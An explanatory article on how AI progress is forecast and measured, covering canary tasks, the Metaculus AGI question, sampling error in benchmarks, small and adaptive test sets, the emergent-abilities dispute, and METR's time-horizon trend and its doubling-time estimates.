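|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey: AI writes a good high-school essay | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by about 2023 |
| 2016 survey: AI matches the best students in the Putnam, a hard university mathematics contest | About 2050 | A DeepSeek model beat the top student's score on a past paper in late 2025 |
| 2016 survey: a robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | No robot could by then |
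| Steinhardt: best score on MATH, a set of contest problems, by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt: best score on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU by June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| 2022 tournament: AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | AI reached the gold standard in July 2025 |

In these cases, forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics and writing, sometimes by decades, and overestimated progress in handling physical objects. The selection is small, and the results are not independent because several reflect the success of large language models.

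Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was accurate on most of five benchmarks related to AI research. One likely reason is that the forecasters had a trend to follow. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, models already scored 0.60 at the time of the survey. By contrast, the best score on MATH in 2021 was about 7%, which was too low to give much indication of when it would rise.

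The experts' broader forecasts are harder to judge and can't be very precise, since the median varied by 75 years with the wording of the question. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) point out in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that the 2016 survey asked about human-level AI in two ways meant to be logically equivalent. The median forecast was 45 years among respondents asked about machines that could outperform people at every task, and 120 years among those asked about machines that could do every job.

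In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey, the median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and that the figure would be 40% in five years. Those five years ended in 2023, but nobody has an agreed list of all paid tasks to check the forecast against. A forecast about an essay or a contest score covers much less, but someone can eventually check it.

Experts have moved their broad forecasts earlier as AI has reached smaller milestones. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 editions of Grace's survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Since neither has happened, we can't yet tell whether the experts changed their forecasts too much or too little.

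### Metaculus's bundle of canaries

Forecasters can ask for several canary tasks together, in the hope that a system that passes them all must be fairly general. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, did this on the forecasting site Metaculus. An earlier version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four conditions:

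- The system reliably passes a Turing test hard enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges cannot tell from a person in a text conversation.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, such as WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems.
- It does as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
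- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A single system has to do all of this and be integrated enough to explain, for instance, how it solved an SAT problem. The question opened in January 2020, two months after a model had passed 90% on the original Winograd sentences, so one of the four canary tasks was already close to being solved.

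*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest condition because it is the only one in which somebody actively tries to expose the machine. By February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, thought only the Atari game remained. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT. However, GPT-3's published scores were slightly below 90% on the original Winograd sentences and only 77.7% on WinoGrande. Mollick also credited a different model for each condition, though newer models could probably meet all three.

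Yet the expected date kept moving later. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was 19 April 2027. By the end of October it was 17 October 2027, and in June 2026 it was 23 June 2028. The median had moved 14 months later in less than ten months, so the event seemed further away than it had the previous summer. Over the same period, the best score by a leading company's model on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 16% to 89%.

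This is understandable because the system has to meet all four conditions. Once a model can meet three, the forecast depends entirely on the fourth.

That last condition may have little to do with how capable models are. Montezuma's Revenge came out in 1984, and companies have little commercial reason to show that a chatbot can learn it. A model that needs several seconds to choose each move would also struggle with a game that runs in real time. Forecasters have repeatedly expected success too soon. A related Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, is about learning the game in under 30 minutes. Its median forecast was July 2025 in December 2024, and had moved to January 2026 by the following May. The median can move back simply because time passes, even if nobody has tried.

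A forecasting question's formal conditions can also delay its answer. The Loebner contest stopped running after 2019, so forecasters have to judge whether some other test is equivalent. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous". The early wording of Anthony's question also required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which developers might find difficult to prove because they train today's models on so much of the internet.

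Forecasts can move just as sharply in the other direction. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median forecast for a stricter question, which also requires robotic skills, had moved from 2057 to 2031 within a year. In either case, the date alone doesn't show whether forecasters changed their minds about AI in general or about one awkward condition in the question.

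Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* discusses a proposal to combine several overlapping questions into a summary index. An index of the four conditions would have risen as models met the first three, even with the fourth, a neglected video game, still unsolved.

### Did critics move the goalposts?

People who are impressed by AI often accuse its critics of moving the goalposts by naming something that machines can't do, then deciding that it never required intelligence once a machine does it. ARC Prize has twice replaced its benchmark with a harder one and is planning another. After models beat the Winograd challenge, its creators concluded that it had been a poor test of common sense.

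The critics can reply that models keep succeeding by narrower methods than anyone expected. Kocijan and colleagues compare the Winograd challenge to checkers, chess and Go, which programs mastered without greatly changing AI as a whole. The Winograd result disappointed them more because everyone understands pronouns, while most people can't play chess well.

The timing of an objection helps separate these explanations. Hofstadter made his in 2011, eight years before models succeeded. In 2012 another researcher asked the challenge's creators whether they would consider a system intelligent just because it passed. ARC Prize published its warning about version 3 before any model had scored 1%. None of them changed their standard after models succeeded. However, Semafor described version 3 at launch as a test that would warn when true AGI arrived, and readers who remembered that would understandably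 feel that someone had changed the standard in September.

Closely related tests provide better evidence, because a model with a broad ability should keep most of its score when the format changes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% and 78.1% on the first two versions of ARC-AGI but 5.8% on the third. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.55%. For these models, high scores on the grid puzzles in the first two versions evidently didn't predict the ability to learn the unfamiliar games in the third. The harness may account for some of the gap, and ARC Prize's list doesn't specify which one each model used.

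The narrow explanation is less convincing for the leading models. Version 1 of ARC lasted five years, version 2 about sixteen months and version 3 less than six months. If every success depended on a trick that worked for only one test, there would be no obvious reason for models to solve each version faster than the last. Greater effort could be part of the reason, because by the end of 2025 OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all reporting ARC scores when they released models. But version 3 used hidden games that people designed from scratch, and Astra learned them in fewer moves than most human players needed. That is hard to describe as a trick, even if the games are much simpler than the real world.

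## How does one task compare with a sample of many?

ARC-AGI-3 has hundreds of games, so one lucky win barely changes a model's score. A forecaster who watches only one canary task can be misled by a single lucky success.

Suppose an employer tries a model on one invoice to estimate how often it would process her company's invoices correctly. The result could mislead her because the model might, by chance, do better or worse on a second try at the same invoice, or because another invoice might have been harder. Even a thousand test invoices might not represent the job, since they may be neater than the ones her suppliers send.

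### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose a model would pass a proportion p of all tasks of some kind, and a tester tries it once on each of n tasks picked at random. Its score will typically miss p by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error next to every benchmark score. The table gives it for two models. The last column shows the lowest true pass rate at which a model would still get a perfect score at least one time in twenty.

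| Tasks | Standard error if p is 50% | Standard error if p is 80% | True rate that gives a perfect score one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 40 points | 5% |
| 10 | 16 points | 13 points | 74% |
| 100 | 5 points | 4 points | 97% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points | 99.7% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. A tester can't estimate the standard error from only one task, because the formula gives zero when the observed pass rate is 100%.

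Many published comparisons use too few questions to support the small differences they report. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

### Why repeating one task doesn't help much

The employer could try her one invoice a hundred times. That would remove most of the error due to chance but none of the error due to her choice of invoice. Miller separates the two. If a tester tries each of n tasks K times, then:

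variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance between tries/K)/n

The standard error is the square root of this. In Miller's example, the model's chances of passing are spread evenly across tasks from 0% to 100%. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the average variance between tries is 1/6. A tester with a hundred tries could divide them in several ways.

| Tasks | Tries at each | Standard error |
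|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 29 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5 points |

A million tries at the one task would still leave an error of 29 points.

*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) shows how misleading a precise result on one question can be. The study gave three models 21 physics questions about relative motion, 30 times each. On a question about adding velocities, Gemini 3 Flash was nearly always right and GPT-5.2 was wrong every time. But all three models were almost perfect on eleven other questions. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 on the velocity question alone could have run it 30 times and wrongly concluded that it knew no mechanics. (The study reports GPT-5.2's results with reasoning enabled separately, so the failure may depend on the setting.)

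Testers can also remove chance by making a model always choose its most likely answer, but Miller advises against this. On a true-or-false question, a model that was right 60% of the time would now always be right, and one that was right 40% of the time would always be wrong. The results look more stable, but testers learn less from each question about how close the model was. In one of Miller's examples, the change triples the variance between questions.

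### Why related questions count for less

Adding tasks helps less when they resemble one another. *Enough is enough*, an informal post on LessWrong, gives the example of testing someone's knowledge of animals with a hundred questions about birds. A keen birdwatcher would do well on all of them but might know nothing about fish.

Let ρ (rho) be the average correlation between results on different questions, once we have allowed for the person's overall ability. Then n questions are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

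n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, ten questions are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2, and a thousand are worth 9.9. The limit is 1/ρ independent questions, which is ten in this case.

Miller used Anthropic's models to measure how much related questions reduce the precision of real benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the questions were as informative as roughly a thousand independent ones. MGSM has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, and its 2,500 items were as informative as about 700 independent ones.

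Some benchmarks have much less overlap. For Omni-MATH, a collection of difficult maths problems, *Enough is enough* estimated that even an unlimited number of similar questions would provide at most as much information as 518 to 1,263 independent ones. With those limits, the benchmark's thousand or so questions provide as much information as about 340 to 560 independent ones. These estimates are rough and varied a lot with the method of calculation.

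Overlap between samples is useful for comparing two models. A sample that happens to be easy tends to raise every model's score, and *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) separates this shared shift from the rest of the sampling error. If both models answer the same questions, the shared shift cancels out of the difference between their scores. For two models that each pass half of a hundred questions, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points with separate samples, and 5 points with the same sample if their results have a correlation of 0.5.

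More questions or more tries will not close the gap between a test and real work. If a model handles 80% of neat invoices and 60% of the ones that reach the office, a test on a thousand neat invoices will give a precise score that is 20 points too high for the office's work. The blogger shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that such gaps are common because benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to collect and quick to check automatically. A score of 90% therefore rarely means that a model would succeed at 90% of the work the benchmark is named after.

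### A hundred questions in place of fourteen thousand

Running thousands of questions is expensive, so researchers have looked for small sets that give nearly the same score. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reduced MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, from about 14,000 questions to 100.

They started with the answers of several hundred models that had taken the whole test. They fitted a version of the item response formula with several abilities instead of one. This described each question by its difficulty and the abilities it needed. They then sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar descriptions and picked the most typical question from each. If a group contained 2% of all the questions, its representative counted for 2% of the score. They used the formula to predict how a new model would do on the questions it had skipped, and combined this prediction with its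 score on the 100.

The estimates missed the full MMLU score by about 2 points on average, and by no more than 4 points for any model except one very weak one. For a model that gets half of the MMLU questions right, an estimate from 100 questions picked at random would miss by about 4 points on average.

An average error of 2 points is fine for roughly estimating a model's level, but leading models are often closer together than that. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested how often small sets of questions put two models in the right order. With ten questions, no method correctly ordered models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, at least 80% of the time. Ranking similar models reliably often took 250 questions, and at that size a random sample was about as good as a carefully chosen one.

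### Tests that adapt to the model

Any fixed set includes some questions that are too easy or too hard to reveal much about a given model. An adaptive test chooses each question in the light of the previous answers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built one that works as follows:

1. Assume the model has average ability, and give it a question of matching difficulty.
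2. Update the estimate of its ability after the answer.
3. Find the five unused questions that would be most informative at that level, and ask one of them at random.
4. Repeat until the standard error of the estimate falls below a set limit, after at least 30 questions and at most 500.

On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the adaptive test used an average of 41 questions from a bank of 5,600. It can also separate models with the same percentage score, because it takes account of which questions each one got right. Ranking models by ability instead of percentage moved between 23% and 31% of them by more than ten places. The study covered more than 3,000 models, so ten places may be a tiny difference.

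Adaptive testing requires knowing how difficult the questions are beforehand, so many models must already have answered them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that a new benchmark or a safety test may not have these earlier results. It proposes a simpler way to reduce testing, which is to keep the questions as they are and stop once there are enough results for a reliable conclusion.

### Where small sets fail

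The methods for choosing questions all learn from older models, and their estimates of a better model's score can be far off. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. In one experiment, the new models were similar to those the methods had learned from. In another, the methods learned from the weaker half of the models and estimated the scores of the top 30%. The table shows the average error of four of the methods, with 50 questions per model.

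| Method | New models similar to old ones | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on random questions | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, with a formula fitted to older models | 2.7 points | 12.8 points |
| *tinyBenchmarks* method | 3.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Random questions, with a corrected prediction | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

On stronger models, the method that did best on familiar ones had almost three times the error of a plain average. Using 200 questions only reduced its error to 11.1 points, because the fitted formula was wrong for strong models. A plain average of 100 random questions had an error of 3.1 points, lower than any method had with 50 questions.

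The last method in the table did better than random questions because it corrects for its prediction errors. It uses older models' answers to predict the new model's answer to every question, compares the predictions with the real answers to the 50 questions the new model was asked, and adjusts the total for the difference. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) repeated the test on stronger models and with several other methods, and again found that only this one did better than random questions.

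Polo and colleagues expected trouble with models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones, and recommended updating the chosen questions regularly. Li and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that their difficulty estimates carried over reasonably well to newer models and to model families they had left out. However, they had removed questions on which good models did not clearly do better than bad ones. This makes sense for measuring general ability, but it also removes many of the questions that would reveal a strong model's strange weaknesses.

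A canary task is a test set with only one item. Forecasters choose it while every model fails it, so they have no data on how passing it relates to anything else.

### How uneven are the models?

*JE-IRT* (2025) compared pairs of models on maths benchmarks and found many questions that the weaker model got right and the stronger one got wrong. If models differed only in general ability, the stronger one would pass everything the weaker one could, so these results suggest that the models had different strengths.

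Chance explains some of these reversals. If two identical models each have a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, then on a single run one will miss, on average, 10% of the questions the other gets right. Repeated runs give better evidence. The physics study ran each question 30 times and found real unevenness. Google's larger Pro model did not beat the cheaper Flash model on any of the 21 questions.

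*Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested ten models on questions about shapes and movement in pictures, and examined five of the questions individually. Only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, seventh overall, solved the one about symmetry, and only GPT-5.6 Sol, fourth overall, solved the one about finding a path. These were the two hardest of the five, and Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed both. A forecaster who had used the path question as a canary task and tested only the leading models would have missed GPT-5.6 Sol's success.

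Six of the nine wrong answers to the path question were identical, because those models didn't account for a change introduced in the question. The nine failures therefore aren't nine independent pieces of evidence that the task is hard. DeepSeek failed differently, because its answer ran out of space mid-sentence.

Stronger models may also differ more from other models in which questions they get wrong. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compared the commonsense questions that 12 models got wrong. The weaker open-weight models mostly missed the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least like any other model's. If that is typical, results from weaker models will be a poor guide to which simple tasks a leading model will fail.

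Small changes to a question can matter as much as the choice of model. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reordered the answer options in multiple-choice questions, and every model changed its choice more often on hard questions than on easy ones. The effect was especially large in reproductions of a model called Jev, which changed about 30% of their choices on easy questions and more than 60% on hard ones. After reordering, the reproductions got wrong between 45% and 53% of the hard ten-option questions they had first answered correctly. Reordering doesn't change the wording, so it tests only one kind of sensitivity. The variants in Humanity's First Exam also change words and objects, and even the top five models failed at least one question in about one in seven families.

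These results are a particular problem for canary tasks, because a first success on a hard question may depend on the exact version the tester used.

### Why single tasks fall suddenly

Models often go from almost always failing a task to doing it reliably within a year, while average scores on large benchmarks climb steadily. The same gradual improvement can produce both patterns.

Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability r, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability r²⁰. The table compares that probability with the model's average score on a small benchmark of four tasks, which have 1, 5, 20 and 100 steps.

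| Reliability per step | Success on the 20-step task | Average over the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 28% |
| 90% | 12% | 40% |
| 95% | 36% | 52% |
| 99% | 82% | 78% |

Success on the 20-step task changes little until reliability is close to 90%, and then rises from 12% to 82%. The average across tasks starts higher and rises more evenly, because success on short tasks improves first and success on long ones later.

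In practice, a model can notice and correct its mistakes. If it gets 90% of steps right and learns to fix half of its errors, its success rate per step rises to 95% and its success rate on the whole task triples. A modest improvement in checking its own work could therefore look like a sudden new ability.

Results on individual steps also predict success on the whole task less precisely than they seem to. If a model gets 97 of 100 steps right, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. The model's true reliability per step could easily be 95% or 99%, so its chance of completing the task could be 36% or 82%.

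An average rises smoothly only if its tasks are first solved at different times. If a thousand tasks each go from failure to success on a random day of the year, the score rises by about a quarter of a percentage point a day. If they all depend on the same missing ability or the same harness setting, the average can jump, just as the result on a single task can. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped when ARC Prize changed the harness, even though the benchmark includes many games.

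### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. In arithmetic, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero and the larger ones did much better. If abilities really appear without warning, developers can't know what their next model will be able to do, and a canary task may be the only notice anyone gets.

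In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in reply that the scoring often produced the jump. A model gets credit for a sum only if every digit is right, which makes a long answer much like a task with many steps. When they instead measured how close the answers were to correct, GPT-3's arithmetic improved steadily with size. They also tested small models on more questions and found that their accuracy was very low but not zero, as we would expect if the earlier tests had been too small to detect it. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

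Wei answered that strict scoring is often appropriate, because someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for a nearly correct answer. His 2022 paper had also acknowledged that finer measures could improve before accuracy did.

Later work gave each side some support. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text, rather than by size. On several benchmarks, scores stayed near chance until the models' predictions reached a certain quality, then began to rise, even under scoring that gave partial credit. So strict scoring can't explain every sudden improvement. The same year, Schaeffer and another group of colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probability a model assigns to each wrong answer as well as to the right one.

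For forecasters, the practical disagreement between Schaeffer and Wei is smaller than it looks. Schaeffer's results give them good reason to look for partial progress before a model succeeds at a canary task. But a smooth measure gives advance warning only if they choose it in time and know what level of it corresponds to success. Wei is right that the full task is what matters to users, and success at it can still come quickly.

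### When one task is the better instrument

Sometimes people care about the task itself. If a mathematician wants to know whether AI can prove a particular conjecture, testing it on a thousand other problems is a poor substitute. The test and the goal are the same, so the choice of task introduces no error. This also applies when a security team asks whether a model can break into one specific system. One verified success answers the question, whatever the model's average on similar tasks.

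One task can also be more informative than a benchmark's average when that average is still near zero. Suppose one model would pass 1% of very hard tasks and another only 0.1%. On a benchmark of a hundred such tasks, the better model scores zero 37% of the time and the worse one 90%. Their averages will often be identical despite the tenfold difference in pass rate. A tester who studies one task closely can see how far each model gets. If no weak model could plausibly pass that task by luck or a shortcut, the first success is strong evidence of a change in capability.

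A single task is usually cheaper. Willison's pelicans cost ten cents at the lowest setting, while Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817. Some canary tasks are expensive too, but a large sample of similar tasks would cost far more. Claude's winning run in Pokémon Red took months, and a hundred games of that length would be impractical.

A single task is also easier to understand. Most people know what it means to finish a children's game, but few could interpret a four-point gain on MMLU-Pro. Success is hard to dispute if everyone has agreed on the pass criterion and the harness. If they haven't, as with Gemini's win in Pokémon Blue, people may still argue about whether a finished game counts.

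These advantages shrink once models can pass a reasonable share of similar tasks. A forecaster who wants to know about the whole class can then test fifty tasks picked at random instead of one, which cuts the standard error from as much as 50 percentage points to about 7.

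## How is the length of tasks turned into a trend?

Once models solve nearly all of a set of fifty tasks, testers need harder ones, and scores on the two sets can't be compared directly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, addresses this by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person takes to do them. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete half the time.

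### From a set of tasks to a trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has six steps:

1. Collect tasks of widely differing lengths. The original suite had 170, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take people a second or two, such as picking the right file from a list, and the longest take up to 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.
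2. Time skilled people on them. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience and paid bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, researchers estimate its length.
3. Run each model about eight times on each task, and mark every run as a pass or a failure.
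4. For each model, fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. Groups of similar tasks get less weight per task, so that 16 variants of one task count as much as four unrelated tasks.
5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
6. Plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

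GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

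### What the slope of the curve means

METR's curve is:

chance of success = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with two changes. A task's difficulty comes from human time instead of from models' answers, and each model, rather than each task, has its own slope. In terms of odds, the formula is simpler:

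odds of success = (h/t)^β

We can recover β for Claude Opus 4.5 from two published horizons. On the original suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (289/27)^β = 4. This gives:

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

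Doubling a task's length therefore reduces Opus 4.5's odds of success by about a third (it multiplies them by 2^−0.58, or about 0.67).

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 24 hours | 28% |
| 167 hours (a month of work) | 11% |

The slope is gentle, so the model sometimes fails tasks that take a minute and might sometimes complete ones that take days. The ends of the table are the least reliable because they depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is too unreliable to take literally.

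The true slope was probably a little steeper. In March, METR (2026) discovered that its software had been penalising steep slopes by mistake, and correcting this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Failures on very short tasks still distorted the estimates. The curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so a few careless failures flatten it, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

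METR compared different curves, and the one that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks gave all models the same slope. This suggests that most of the apparent differences in slope between models are noise.

### Why there are several doubling times

In the original paper, the horizon doubled every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and compared the trends.

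| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old results for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Seemingly small differences in doubling time compound quickly. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

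The table shows faster growth in recent years. *METR Time Horizons* links this to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It forecasts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, when this kind of training will take up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets and presumably can't keep expanding so fast.

The choice of tasks explains the difference between the columns. On the enlarged suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. These changes make the trend line steeper by lowering its start and raising its end. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for selecting them.

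Errors in the human times have a similar effect if they are larger for some task lengths than for others. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of only about 70 days from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. People had guessed how long each repair would take an engineer already familiar with the code, and they underestimated the easiest repairs most. As a result, weak models' measured horizons were too short and later growth appeared too fast.

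If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, though, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts, for instance, raised them by 28% to 47%. The check could not cover the possible bias from METR giving harder tasks to stronger people.

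Even correctly measured doublings may not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through this range between GPT-4, with a horizon under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of about an hour, so some of the apparent acceleration around 2024 may come from the scale. This doesn't explain why growth stayed fast after models had passed 30 minutes.

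### How far apart the forecasts end up

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a model will reach a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work. Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes on the enlarged suite, so reaching 167 hours requires log₂(10,020/320), or about five, more doublings. The table gives the dates for this and two other horizons.

| Horizon | If it doubles every 89 days | If it doubles every 196 days |
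|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a week of work) | August 2026 | June 2027 |
| 167 hours (a month) | February 2027 | July 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | December 2027 | June 2030 |

The two forecasts are 17 months apart for a one-month horizon and two and a half years apart for a one-year horizon. The starting point matters less. Opus 4.5's 95% confidence interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes, roughly a factor of two in each direction, and an error that large shifts every forecast date by about one doubling time.

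Both columns also assume that the doubling time stays constant. An AI system that could complete a task of any length would have an infinite horizon, so the doubling time would have to shorten at some point before such a system existed. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) pointed out that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model can move the date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, depending on how much easier each doubling is than the last.

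Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI models would reach a one-month horizon on software tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031, or sooner if the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 continued. The next table checks how well their two growth rates predicted the following year. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes on the enlarged suite, and applies doubling times of 207 days (the long-run trend) and 143 days (the paper's figure for 2024 models).

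| Model | Forecast at 207 days | Forecast at 143 days | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1 h 44 min | 2 h 13 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2 h 30 min | 3 h 45 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 h 11 min | 5 h 21 min | 12 h |

Both rates were too slow. METR's March correction would somewhat lower the measurements for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Excluding the tasks that METR has made public lowers the figure for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is still above both forecasts.

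In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 fell well short, and he concluded that progress that year was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. In November, METR similarly described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, as on trend. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later than the arguments for very fast progress had suggested.

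### When models outgrow the tasks

To locate a model's 50% horizon well, testers need shorter tasks that the model usually passes and longer tasks that it usually fails. No task in METR's enlarged suite takes more than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. Where METR could compare estimates with measured times, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

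A few tasks can therefore change a leading model's result a great deal. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% when the public tasks were removed, mainly because the model had done extremely well on a handful of machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these problems. METR also expects its length estimates for the longest tasks to be too high on average, because a task is more likely to be counted among the longest if its length is overestimated. Adjusting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure.

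Critics had noticed the shortage of tasks earlier. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which leading models improved during 2025. Since the topics were public, a company could raise its models' horizons by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objected that the confidence intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlapped substantially, though Sonnet was obviously better.

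In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said the team made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. The team mainly wanted to estimate the trend, and because horizons range from seconds to hours, the trend is clear even though each horizon could be wrong by a factor of two. Comparisons between models are also a little more precise than the error bars suggest, because all the models take the same tasks. But neither point helps much with a forecast that depends on the latest two or three models.

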